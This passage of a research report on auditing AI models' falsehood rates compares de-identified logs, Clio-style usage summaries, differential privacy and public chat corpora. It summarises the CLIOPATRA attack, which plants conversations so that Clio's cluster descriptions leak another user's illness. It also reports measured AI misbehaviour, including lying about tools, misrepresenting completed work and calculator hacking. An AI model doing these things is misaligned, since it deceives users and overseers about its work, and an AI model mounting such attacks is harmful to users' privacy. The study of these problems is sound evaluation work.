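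Outside reviewers could check the judge using de-identified copies of some answers, but they couldn't verify claims about people whose names are hidden. Someone with permission to see the originals would have to review those. Privacy also limits the judge's web searches, because searching for a private person's name sends it outside the secure environment. The developer could block such searches and report how many answers the judge couldn't check as a result.

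### Scoring a subsample in both forms

Certifiers may still want de-identified questions that they can keep, inspect and put to later models. They may also be unable to get any other kind, as with the ChatGPT logs that a US court ordered OpenAI to release. In either case, the developer can estimate the distortion by scoring the model's answers to a random subsample of the questions in both original and de-identified form.

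Suppose the developer does this with 2,000 questions. The model answers 100 of the originals falsely (5.0%) and 76 of the de-identified versions (3.8%). For 40 questions, only the original gets a false answer, and for 16, only the de-identified version does. De-identification lowers the rate by 1.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.7 points. Two separate samples of 2,000 questions would give a margin of about 1.3 points, because the questions would differ as well as their wording. If a larger de-identified sample then gives a rate of 3.6%, adding back the 1.2 points gives a corrected estimate of about 4.8%.

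The developer should draw the subsample before the filter removes any questions. A subsample drawn afterward would show how much altered wording changes the rate, but not how much the removed questions would have changed it. The developer should also report the difference separately for questions about people, places and the user's own documents, since opposite errors can cancel out in the overall figure. Each new model needs its own comparison, because one model may decline to answer a question about PERSON-2 while another guesses.

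## Usage summaries that reveal no individual conversation

A certifier may get no logged questions, not even de-identified ones. It can still use a usage summary to decide how many questions in its sample should be about topics such as tax or cooking, but it has to find the questions elsewhere.

### How Clio groups conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Anthropic's tool for making such summaries in *Clio*, a paper named after it. Clio works on a random sample of conversations, in seven steps:

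1. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user asked for. Its instructions forbid personal details and proper nouns. Software computes simpler attributes, such as the number of turns.
2. Another model turns each answer about the user's request into an embedding of 768 numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means divides the embeddings into a chosen number of clusters, placing each one with the nearest cluster centre.
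4. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads 50 of the short answers from a cluster and the 50 nearest ones outside it. It then writes a title and a two-sentence description that fit the cluster but not its neighbours.
5. Software drops clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts.
6. Claude arranges the remaining clusters, often thousands of them, under broader headings.
7. Claude checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals private information.

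Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at about $49 for 100,000 conversations.

### Tests of accuracy and privacy

To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 broad topics in 15 languages. Clio put 94% of them under the right topic overall, and more than 92% in every language. On a similar set about harmful topics, it got 84% right.

If Clio sorts 94% of real conversations correctly, its topic shares are within 6 percentage points of the true ones in total variation distance. With falsehood rates between 2% and 30%, as in the earlier three-category example, this error could shift the reweighted falsehood rate by at most 1.7 points.

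Accuracy on real traffic is probably lower than in the test, where Clio only had to sort its clusters under 20 headings that the researchers supplied. When it made its own headings, it put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". Each real conversation also goes into only one cluster, even though about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026).

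Tamkin and colleagues tested privacy by running an automated check at three stages on a sample of 5,000 real conversations. About 10% of the conversations contained details that could identify a person or a specific organisation. This fell to about 1.5% after the first step, and the check found no such details in the final cluster descriptions.

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and opened it to three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation nonprofit METR. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that each group studied about 250,000 conversations but saw only categories and percentages. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed, although they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.

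Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, had more success against a copy of Clio that they ran themselves. They planted conversations designed to make a cluster description reveal the illness in somebody else's conversation. The targets were invented patients whose age, gender and five symptoms the attacker already knew. With Claude models, the attack revealed the illness of 26% of targets when Clio analysed 1,000 conversations and 2% when it analysed 100,000, and every illness it identified was correct.

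Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because the planted conversations would have to be picked in a random sample from a very large volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers or their acquaintances may know a study's design, and that Clio's protection then depends on how hard it is to plant enough conversations. The risk to any one user looks small, but Clio's design provides no way to bound it.

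### Differential privacy

Differential privacy sets such a limit. It guarantees that if software makes a summary twice, once with a certain conversation in the data and once without it, every possible result is almost equally likely both times. The summary therefore reveals very little about that conversation. This holds regardless of what else a reader knows or what other conversations an attacker has planted.

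Let M be the process that makes the summary, including some random noise. For any two sets of conversations x and x′ that differ by one conversation, and any set of possible results E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

The number ε limits how much one conversation can change the probability of a result. The limit is a factor of about 1.04 when ε is 0.04, 2.7 when ε is 1, and 148 when ε is 5. The number δ is a small allowance for exceeding that factor.

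In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) at Google built a version of Clio with this guarantee. Their software adds noise to the cluster centres and sizes, and skips clusters that seem too small. A model then labels several conversations in each cluster with up to five keywords each, chosen from a fixed list of about 200. The software adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes the cluster's description from the most frequent keywords without seeing any conversation.

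### What a tighter guarantee costs

Liu and colleagues ran Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M and counted how many topics in an ordinary, non-private summary it also found. Each total for ε below is the sum of the values they used for the separate steps.

| Total ε | Topics recovered |
|---|---|
| No limit | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

As the privacy guarantee tightened from 17 to 5, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Liu and colleagues suspect that the method systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation, but they couldn't tell which. A reader might not notice the gaps, since a language model comparing descriptions of the same conversations chose the private ones 62% to 70% of the time.

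Liu and colleagues attribute most of the lost accuracy to the noise in locating the clusters. Counting adds much less error, since at ε = 1 the noise typically changes a cluster's size by only one or two conversations. A certifier who supplies a fixed list of categories and asks only for counts should therefore lose very little accuracy.

Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *SHIP*, where a model answered questions about WildChat using only private summaries. With a fixed list of categories, it got 39% of the answers right at ε = 10 and 35% at ε = 1, so the tighter privacy guarantee lowered accuracy by only four percentage points. The low scores suggest that the categories, which a model had chosen without seeing the data, were too coarse for detailed questions.

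Chen and colleagues' method, SHIP, finds categories in the data and has a model suggest others that the noise may have hidden. It scored 63% at ε = 1, against 6% for Urania. They acknowledge that they designed SHIP for this kind of question and that their answer key has the same three-level structure as SHIP's categories, which may favour SHIP.

Google has also used Urania on real traffic. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation…* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 2.1 million conversations with Google's chatbot Gemini, with a total ε of at most 0.04. Random sampling makes a low ε easier to reach, since most conversations never enter the sample. For instance, if a summary of a random sample of one in 4,000 conversations has an ε of 5 for the sample, its ε for all the traffic is about 0.04.

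The study produced roughly 800 clusters, but the noise ruled out precise comparisons of how people worded their requests. Tucker-Ray and colleagues also excluded conversations that didn't fit their five categories, so a certifier couldn't use the results as a complete breakdown of image requests.

The guarantee in both Google studies covers one conversation, not one person. For someone who has discussed the same illness in 20 conversations, the effective ε can be 20 times as large. Liu and colleagues leave protecting whole users as an open problem. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) offers this protection as an option, by limiting how much each user can contribute.

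### Cluster shares as weights

A certifier who already has a set of questions can sort them into the developer's clusters and reweight the results by each cluster's share of conversations. If the developer summarises 1,000 conversations and suppresses any cluster with fewer than 50, the summary will leave out every cluster that makes up less than 5% of those conversations.

| Cluster | Real conversations | Share of test questions | Falsehood rate |
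|---|---|---|---|
| School science | 500 | 20% | 2% |
| Travel planning | 300 | 20% | 5% |
| Tax and benefits | 160 | 60% | 10% |
| Drug interactions (suppressed) | 40 | 0% | 30% |

The unweighted test gives a falsehood rate of 7.4%. The certifier sees only the top three clusters, which make up 52%, 31% and 17% of the conversations visible to it. Weighting the test by these shares gives a rate of 4.3%. The true rate is 5.3%, assuming that the test questions in each cluster are as hard as real ones. Weighting therefore turns a 2.1-point overestimate into a 1.0-point underestimate.

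If the developer also publishes the sample size, the certifier can work out that 4% of conversations are missing, so the true rate must be between 4.1% and 8.1%. Anthropic's privacy rules allow this kind of subtraction as long as it doesn't expose a person, small group or organisation.

These are shares of conversations, but a certificate may describe replies. Suppose conversations in the three visible clusters average 2, 3 and 8 replies. Tax and benefits, with 17% of conversations, would then account for 40% of replies, and the weighted rate would rise to 6.1%. Clio can report the number of turns, so the developer could supply these averages. The certifier also needs to know how Anthropic drew the sample, because some Clio studies weighted all conversations equally and others gave longer ones more weight.

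Anthropic warns that two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and that differences in cluster size may come from randomness in the model's output. If a second run moved 60 conversations from travel to tax, the weighted rate would rise from 4.3% to 4.6%.

Anthropic recommends measuring how common something is by classifying conversations into fixed categories, and using the open-ended clusters to understand what each category contains. A certifier should do the same, using the fixed categories to set the weights and the clusters to find what the categories have missed.

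### Writing questions from cluster descriptions

A certifier without a suitable question set can have people or a language model write one from the descriptions. With the shares above, a test of 1,000 questions would have about 170 on tax and benefits. Anthropic used clusters in a similar way when it tested which tasks its model Claude Mythos Preview prefers. Clusters of real use informed 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks, according to the *Clio* entry in an online index to the model's system card.

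The new questions will have the right topics, but a description contains little information about how people ask. Suppose a user asks why Einstein failed maths at school, which he didn't. Clio, leaving out proper nouns, might summarize this as a question about a scientist's education, and the cluster might be called "Answer questions about the history of science". Someone writing questions from that title would probably not include a false premise. If 10% of real questions contain one, and the model answers 20% of those and 3% of the others falsely, its real rate of false answers is 4.7%, but a test without false premises would measure 3%.

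Names are a particular problem because many factual questions are about a person or an organisation. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the privacy measures may hide clusters about some public figures and organisations.

The summary also loses the earlier conversation. When people checked 200 of Clio's conversation summaries, 96% were accurate, and the main fault was that summaries of long conversations left out some of the user's requests. When Chen and colleagues used SHIP to record the order of topics in each conversation, the results also understated the number of topics covered.

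A developer can recover some of this information by having its model answer more questions about each conversation, such as whether the user assumed something false or whether the last message makes sense alone. The outside groups in Anthropic's pilot wrote their own questions. Anthropic found that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and that the mistake is hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The groups first tested their questions on WildChat, but some that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic.

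Questions also need a "none" option. Anthropic found that when Claude has to name a problem in every conversation, it names one even if nothing went wrong. If asked which false premise a message contains, it would presumably report some that aren't there.

### Rare topics

Anthropic's tool announcement, *Clio* (2024), explains that minimum cluster sizes are meant to hide rare topics, which might be specific to individuals. Losing these topics is a serious problem for a truthfulness audit if models make more mistakes on unusual subjects.

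A larger sample helps because the minimum is a number of conversations, not a share. With 100,000 conversations instead of 1,000, the drug interactions cluster would have about 4,000, easily meeting the minimum. But a topic that comes up once in 50,000 conversations would appear only about 20 times in a million. There may be a great many such topics, and together they could make up a substantial part of use.

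Anthropic also merges some small clusters instead of dropping them. Their conversations then count towards the shares, but the description may not mention their topic, in which case the certifier tests the model on something else. Anthropic also suppresses overlaps that are too small, so a summary could show many tax questions and many conversations in Georgian, but nothing about tax questions in Georgian.

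Some clusters are removed for reasons other than size. Before sharing results with the pilot groups, Anthropic's staff altered or removed clusters covering 3% to 4% of conversations in each study, mainly because the clusters described ways around the model's safeguards.

Clustering errors instead of requests can reveal rare topics that matter. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had language models search ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood had worsened, decide whether ChatGPT was to blame, and group the failures they found. In one case, a user asked about an earthquake they had just felt, but ChatGPT used outdated sources and confidently described a different one.

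A certifier could use a list of such failures to add topics that a summary of ordinary use would leave out. The certifier couldn't estimate a falsehood rate from the list, because the search starts from users' reactions and many people don't notice false answers. To publish groups of errors, the developer would also need to set a minimum group size.

### Clusters made by the developer's own model

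Anthropic's Claude carries out most of Clio's steps, so the model under audit, or a related model, determines which topics the audit covers. It may misclassify the same questions that it answers wrongly. If a model fails to identify a name as that of a new medicine, for example, it may classify a question about it as shopping and also answer it wrongly. The summary would then understate the share of medical questions, and an audit built on it would include too few of the questions that the model gets wrong.

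Claude's descriptions also tend to make conversations sound worse than they are. Anthropic warns that ordinary legal guidance may appear in a cluster description as "uncredentialed legal advice". A certifier who wrote questions from that description might make them more extreme than the questions users really asked.

As a check, a developer could run another company's open model on the same conversations inside its own systems, and the certifier could compare the two sets of shares. Tamkin and colleagues published Clio's prompts, and Annamalai and colleagues ran the process with models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families as well as Claude. Agreement wouldn't rule out shared mistakes, but a large difference would show which categories need attention. Some settings may have to stay secret. For example, Anthropic doesn't disclose the number of clusters, because people coordinating misuse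 of Claude could use it to work out how much activity would escape notice.

### How much the shares alone can correct

One answer to these objections is that getting the topics right removes the largest error, even if the questions are imperfect. It removed most of the error in the earlier three-category example. Topics can also differ widely between real datasets. Web and mobile app development made up more than 10% of the Claude.ai conversations that Tamkin and colleagues analysed, while WildChat contained many requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

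However, this depends on how the test questions were chosen. On a hard test such as SimpleQA, a model's falsehood rate may be high in every subject. If the model got at least 25% of the questions wrong in every subject, the weighted average would be at least 25% whatever the weights.

Cluster shares are therefore most useful when the test questions were not selected for difficulty. If the test is deliberately hard, cluster shares correct only the smaller part of the error. The certifier then also needs falsehood rates from some real questions in each cluster, and the developer can score those questions inside its own systems.

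## Public chat corpora as stand-ins for private traffic

A certifier who needs the wording of real questions, not only their topics, can download public chat corpora. The certifier can then put the same questions to every company's models without asking any developer for data, and other people can repeat the audit. However, each corpus contains only people who used a particular website, shared a conversation or joined a study, so none is a random sample of a product's users.

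### Where the conversations come from

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built the best-known corpus, *WildChat*, by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Hugging Face, a website popular with AI programmers. Visitors needed no account but had to agree twice to the release of their chats. The researchers acknowledge that most users probably belonged to the IT community, that links on Reddit brought in members of particular forums, and that anonymity may have attracted people with requests they wouldn't make under their own names. At least one of two automated filters flagged 10.5% of user messages as toxic.

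*AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that free access may also have attracted people who have low incomes or live in countries where ChatGPT is banned. Russia, mainland China and Hong Kong account for 30% of user locations in WildChat, which fits that explanation.

LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a demonstration page for the model Vicuna and from Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) reports that most users were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to test the latest models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions, with adversarial and explicit prompts concentrated near the start. People who are testing a model may ask trick questions, or questions they already know the answer to, so the model's falsehood rate could be higher or lower than in ordinary use. A newer collection,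 Arena-human-preference-140K, has the same problem because its conversations come from people voting for the better of two models.

ShareGPT and ShareChat contain conversations that users chose to share afterwards, in ShareGPT's case through a browser extension. To build ShareChat, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (*SHARECHAT*, 2025) searched the Internet Archive for public links to conversations with ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. They argue that people behave more naturally when they don't know that researchers will read their messages. But users had already seen the answers when they decided what to share. They presumably chose replies that were impressive, funny or absurdly wrong, so the questions may be unusually easy or unusually hard.

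The InVivoGPT donors recruited by Karnam and colleagues also wrote their messages before they knew of the study, and they handed over whole histories instead of favourite conversations. The sample is still unusual, since 61% of donors were men and 63% were under 35. Health was the most common topic, at 10.1% of conversations, whereas Hicke and Tomlinson put it at 4.7% among WildChat's light users. The two studies classified topics differently, but a lower share in WildChat is plausible if people avoid discussing their health when they know their chats will be published.

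*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses a larger paid panel of 2,626 people in the US, who sent more than 1.1 million prompts to ChatGPT and Gemini from July to October 2025.

| Corpus | Conversations | Period | How it selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, first release | 1.04 million | April 2023 to May 2024 | Free access in return for publication |
| WildChat-4.8M | 4.7 million | April 2023 to July 2025 | The same |
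| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million | April to August 2023 | Visitors trying out and comparing models |
| Arena-human-preference-140K | About 140,000 | 2025 | Visitors voting on answers |
| ShareGPT | 94,000 | In use by March 2023 | Users sharing chosen conversations |
| ShareChat | 143,000 | April 2023 to October 2025 | Users posting public links |
| InVivoGPT | 138,000 | December 2022 to January 2026 | Paid donors of whole histories |

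A large corpus can contain little data for a particular product. ChatGPT accounts for 72% of ShareChat, while Claude accounts for only 946 conversations. People also use the products differently. Requests for information make up 63% of messages to Perplexity but 34% of messages to ChatGPT. A certifier should therefore not treat the pooled corpus as typical of any of the five products.

### Scripts, placeholders and missing sources

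Much of the later WildChat data doesn't come from people chatting. In the version Hicke and Tomlinson analysed, 39% of conversations share their first 500 characters with at least 99 others. The largest group with a shared opening contains about 200,000 conversations, in which the model is told to play a character called Zexy in a chat group for the game Blockman Go. Nine of the ten largest groups arrived in bursts after September 2024.

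Hicke and Tomlinson mostly avoided this traffic by using only earlier conversations. An auditor who wants recent questions could instead remove conversations with repeated openings, although this would miss scripts with short or varying openings.

Privacy filters have also altered the public corpora. Suh and Chang found markers such as name placeholders in 28% of the LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations they examined. In ShareChat, 50% of conversations contained markers for redacted text, web addresses or dates, compared with about 1% in both versions of WildChat. Some questions in these corpora are therefore altered or lost, as in de-identified logs.

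Longer conversations may also lack the sources behind earlier answers. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined answers in ShareChat and WildChat that made a claim users could check. About 32% of these answers appealed to research, experts or another authority, but only 1.3% contained a written-out web address. An auditor who replays such a conversation often can't give the new model the pages the old one relied on.

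### Testing WildChat against production data

Sheahan and Carroll tested whether replaying WildChat conversations can predict how a model behaves in real use. They took about 100,000 WildChat conversations and had five OpenAI models (o3 and the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) each write a new final reply. They used a judge model to check the replies for 19 kinds of disallowed content or misaligned behaviour. They then compared the rates with those in production, which they estimated from at least about 200,000 conversations per model.

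Predictions from WildChat were more accurate than the age of its data would suggest. The correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the production rate. WildChat prompts also elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in production, although the original conversations predate that behaviour.

A factor of 11 is still a very wide margin. If every category has a prediction for every model, there are 95 predictions, and about five of them were off by more than that. Also, about two-thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting, which gives a model little opportunity to say something false.

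In the related paper, Williams and colleagues report a smaller average error, a factor of 2.44, but only for three of the models (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). For the same models, recent private conversations gave an average error of a factor of 1.75. The factor of 1.5 in OpenAI's summary of the replay study is a median. The next table separates the figures by what they cover.

| Behaviour and source | Models | Average error if the judge sees the model's reasoning | If it doesn't |
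|---|---|---|---|
| All tracked categories, Williams and colleagues | 3 | 2.44 | Not reported |
| Misaligned behaviour, Williams and colleagues | 3 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Misaligned behaviour, Sheahan and Carroll | 5 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

The results are compatible. Sheahan and Carroll note that some of their figures differ because they included more models, and the comparable averages are 2.5 and 3.6. If both are simple averages, the errors for the two additional models, o3 and GPT-5, must have averaged about 5.

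### The categories closest to truthfulness

The predictions were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, where errors were about 37 times as large as in the rest. The six include fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty, the two closest to truthfulness, along with lying about tools, misrepresenting completed work, promising background work and calculator hacking. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that these behaviours depend on tools and long tasks, which are largely absent from WildChat.

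The factor of 37 probably doesn't describe a typical prediction in these categories. An error factor can't be less than 1, so if the six categories averaged at least 37, the average over all eight kinds of misaligned behaviour would be at least 28, not 3.6. The two figures presumably use different kinds of average, with a few very large errors raising the larger one.

Even so, chance can't explain large errors in the categories closest to truthfulness. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in about 320 of every 100,000 production replies. A sample of 100,000 conversations would normally measure a rate of that size to within about 10%, so a much larger error has to come from the conversations or the test conditions.

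An outside certifier would have further disadvantages. Sheahan and Carroll ran the models on WildChat with the same surrounding software as in production, which outsiders usually can't do. Hiding the model's reasoning from the judge roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, though this matters less in a truthfulness audit, where the judge assesses truth rather than honesty.

Neither study measured honest factual mistakes. If WildChat's predictions for them were off by the average factor of 2.44, a measured falsehood rate of 5% could correspond to a true rate of about 2% or 12%. The error might be smaller, because factual mistakes are common and many occur without tool use. But a certifier can't safely assume this, because the results for fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty were poor.

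### Comparing models on the same questions

Public questions may be more useful for comparing models than for certifying how often a model shows a given behaviour. For each kind of behaviour, Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models once by their rates on WildChat and once by their rates in production, and the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57. Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in production and were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is informative but not enough to settle a close comparison.

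Sheahan and Carroll also tested 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, an automated testing tool from Anthropic, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. This agreement doesn't show that either method matches real use, and Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may be measuring general model quality.

WildChat's users were talking to OpenAI's models, and Williams and colleagues caution that nobody has established whether the dataset predicts the behaviour of other companies' models equally well.

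### WildChat users and Bing Copilot users

Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat conversations from before September 2024 with their Bing Copilot data and found large differences in what people wanted. Simple factual lookups fell from 32% to 17% of tasks in WildChat over the period, and from 62% to 49% in Copilot. Text generation rose from 23% to 55% in WildChat but only from 6% to 12% in Copilot.

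WildChat's conversations as a whole most closely resemble those of Copilot's heaviest users. Hicke and Tomlinson compared the two using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. WildChat's topics had a divergence of 0.19 from those of Copilot's heavy users and 0.28 from those of its light users. For kinds of task, the figures were 0.26 and 0.34. Even people who used WildChat on only a few days often asked for programming help (14.5% of their conversations, against 5.1% for Copilot's light users) or creative writing (21.6% against 3.5%).

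Part of the gap comes from the products, since Bing Copilot grew out of a search engine and its users probably look up more facts than ChatGPT's do. The comparison shows that WildChat would be a poor sample for certifying Bing Copilot, but it can't show how much WildChat differs from ChatGPT's private traffic.

The measured share of each query type also depends on how conversations are classified. Zhao and colleagues put 6.3% of WildChat's English conversations in a category called factual information, far below Hicke and Tomlinson's share for lookups. If a certifier reweights WildChat to match a developer's usage summary, the same classifier has to sort both sets of conversations, or the weights will partly reflect differences in how categories are defined.

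### Identifying a conversation's source

Suh and Chang tested how distinctive the public corpora are by training a classifier to identify which of seven corpora a conversation came from. The seven were those in the first table, except InVivoGPT, plus a set of conversations that Anthropic paid people to write. Suh and Chang used 50,000 English conversations from each, removed markers such as name placeholders, and hid the assistant's replies. The classifier was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing.

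Length explains little of this result. In a smaller test with three corpora, where chance was 33.3%, the classifier scored 72.5% on all the user's messages and 68.8% on the first message alone. It scored 38.8% when given only the number of turns and words. Converting the text to lower case made almost no difference.

They then selected conversations so that pairs of corpora matched in topic, task, the way users followed up, and length.

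| Pair of corpora | Accuracy before matching | Accuracy after matching |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M | 78.7% | 74.9% |
| WildChat and ShareGPT | 86.2% | 83.2% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT | 83.4% | 77.4% |

Matching lowered accuracy by only 3 to 6 points. Some of the remaining differences may not affect the falsehood rate, but a certifier who has corrected WildChat's mix of topics still can't assume that the questions within each topic resemble those in private traffic.

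Matching in the other direction worked better. When Suh and Chang selected conversations with similar classifier scores, the difference in tasks between LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT fell from 13 points to 1.6, close to the level expected by chance. This suggests that a developer could help a certifier without releasing any conversations.

The developer could train a classifier inside its own systems to distinguish WildChat conversations from production traffic. It could then give the certifier a weight of s/(1 − s) for each WildChat conversation, where s is the classifier's estimated probability that the conversation came from production. A conversation with s = 0.8 would get a weight of 4, and one with s = 0.2 would get a weight of 0.25.

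Suh and Chang used such weights to choose training conversations for models that imitate users. These models fit the target corpus better than models trained on randomly selected conversations, but Suh and Chang didn't test falsehood rates. The weights also couldn't add kinds of questions that WildChat lacks, such as those about attached files. The certifier would also need a way to check the developer's classifier.

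### How a corpus can predict rates and misrepresent users

WildChat's success at prediction despite its unusual users is less surprising given how little precision is needed. The behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll tracked differ in frequency by up to four orders of magnitude. A corpus can separate the common ones from the rare ones even if its users are far from typical, because the model's training largely determines whether it does something often or almost never.

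A certificate needs much more precision. If a model states a falsehood in 6% of lookups and 2% of other queries, as in the earlier example of drift, its overall rate is 4.0% with Copilot's final share of lookups and 2.7% with WildChat's. The WildChat figure is too low by a factor of 1.5, which would be a smaller error than the average in the OpenAI tests, but a certificate that stated 2.7% would miss about a third of the falsehoods.

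Reweighting can correct this error by giving each lookup in WildChat a weight of about 3 and everything else about 0.6, but it can't correct any differences in difficulty within each kind of task.

A certifier could run the audit on several corpora and report the rate for each. If WildChat gives 3% and ShareChat gives 7%, the choice of questions matters a great deal for this model. If both give 4%, that is mildly reassuring, but the two corpora may have the same gaps. For example, neither would contain much confidential work, since few people would knowingly publish it.

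The certifier should also compare how users in each corpus respond to answers. Biswas and Lin found that ShareChat users questioned or disputed 30.3% of the checkable answers they replied to, compared with 25.2% in WildChat. Part of this gap may come from the different models in the two corpora, but the conversation prefixes still differ. This matters because a model may be more likely to abandon a correct answer after a user has objected to it.

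### Old questions and training data

WildChat's questions about current events are probably too easy now because of their age. A recent model has probably seen many accounts of the events of 2023 in training. Today's users ask about this week's news, for which the model has to rely on search. An audit with WildChat questions would miss the mistakes that arise when the search fails.

The audited model may also have been trained on these conversations. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on WildChat to show the corpus was useful, and Vicuna's developers trained it on ShareGPT. Any company can do the same, and outsiders may never find out. Training on corrected answers would make the model look more truthful on these questions than on new ones. Training on the original replies could teach it GPT-3.5's mistakes.

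One check is to compare the model's falsehood rates on conversations from before and after its training cutoff. Yan and colleagues are still adding newly shared conversations to ShareChat, which could supply the later group. The certifier should limit the comparison to questions whose answers don't change, such as how vaccines work. Otherwise, a higher rate on the later conversations might only mean that questions about recent events are harder.

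### Collecting new conversations

Certifiers can't use InVivoGPT because Karnam and colleagues don't share the histories and will delete them within three years of finishing the project. But certifiers can copy the method. Each donor received at most $12, so 300 donors would cost no more than $3,600 before recruitment fees and staff time. A certifier could also drop the minimum of 100 conversations to include light users.

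Precision depends more on the number of donors than on the number of conversations. If individual users' falsehood rates typically differ from the average by 4 percentage points, 300 randomly chosen donors would give the average per-user rate to within about half a point at best, however many conversations each contributed. The larger concern is that people with sensitive histories may refuse to take part.

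Pooling existing corpora avoids the cost of recruiting participants. The AI Observatory combines seven sets of conversations that researchers collected with users' consent. One of its leaders, Anka Reuel, points out in MIT Media Lab's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* that no independent source corroborates what companies report about how people use AI. The pooled data can be a rough check on those reports, but it represents only people who consented.

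Sheahan and Carroll want AI companies to check open datasets, collected with users' consent, against their private traffic. For a truthfulness certificate, the most useful check would be for a developer to apply one factuality judge to answers from both WildChat and production, then publish both falsehood rates for each kind of question. OpenAI already has the conversations, replay software and factuality judge for this test.

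## Synthetic queries and how closely they match real ones

A certifier who can't get enough real queries can have a language model write synthetic ones. They cost almost nothing, can cover any topic, and needn't contain anyone's private messages. How closely they match real queries depends largely on what the model is given to work from.

### Five ways to generate queries

| Method | What the generator works from | Real usage data it needs |
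|---|---|---|
| From documents | A web page, manual or article | None |
| From descriptions | A topic, a task or an imaginary user | None, or topic shares to set the proportions |
| By paraphrase | Real queries, which it rewords or imitates | A small sample of real queries |
| Trained simulator | Patterns learned from real conversations | Thousands of conversations |
| Private generator | The same patterns, learned with a privacy guarantee | Thousands of conversations, which stay with the developer |

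The simplest method is to have a model read a page, such as an encyclopedia article, and write questions that the page answers.

A generator can also write queries from a description of a topic or an imaginary user (a persona), such as a 55-year-old school counsellor who likes short trips to the countryside. Personas add variety, but models tend to caricature them. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had models answer survey questions as people with given demographics. Politics explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67% among simulated ones. The study covers survey answers rather than queries, but a generator that exaggerates in the same way might have pensioners ask mostly about pensions.

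The generator may also write a query that doesn't match its instructions. *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (2026) examined 9,000 synthetic shopping queries, including 927 that every program tested failed to interpret. In 37.2% of those failures, the query didn't express the request given to the generator. An auditor should therefore check the question behind each apparent error before counting it against the model.

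Paraphrasing starts from real queries, which the generator rewords or uses as examples of style. *CASTLE* (2026) compared five generators for a search service, using a divergence that is zero when two sets of queries match on features such as length. Its own method, which imitates queries that people wrote in a survey, had a divergence of 1.01 from real queries, and a version that imitates real queries had 0.75. The other three methods had between 9 and 13. The survey queries had only 0.15, so asking people for queries matched real queries more closely than any of the generators did. Paraphrases of logged queries can still contain names and other private details, which brings back the problems of de-identification.

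A trained simulator takes a goal and the conversation so far, then writes the user's next message or ends the conversation. Unlike a replayed log, it can respond to what the audited model has just said, so an auditor can test whole conversations.

A private generator is trained on real conversations under differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can affect the trained generator. Developers typically enforce this limit by capping each conversation's influence during training and adding noise. The developer can then give the certifier any number of generated queries without weakening the privacy guarantee.

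*DP-RFT* (2026) trained such a generator on WildChat. Its message lengths matched the originals more closely overall than a rival method's, but the rival better reproduced the split between short user messages and long replies. *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality* (2025) found that privacy also lowers the quality of the text. For an audit, the loss of unusual questions may matter more. If only a handful of conversations contain a certain kind of question, a generator that is allowed to learn very little from each conversation will probably not reproduce it.

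### Questions that always have an answer

*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) compared synthetic and authentic queries for a chatbot that answers students' questions at a Warsaw university faculty. The chatbot uses retrieval, meaning it searches a collection of documents and answers from what it finds. Google's Gemini Notebook wrote 1,851 synthetic questions from the faculty's web pages and documents. In a survey, students supplied 322 authentic questions that they had recently needed answers to.

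| | Synthetic | Authentic |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Different pages needed | 165 | 53 |
| Share of questions about the top three pages | 15.1% | 44.4% |
| Questions with no single page that answers them | 0% | 49% |
| Right page in the top five, best search method | 0.896 | 0.545 |
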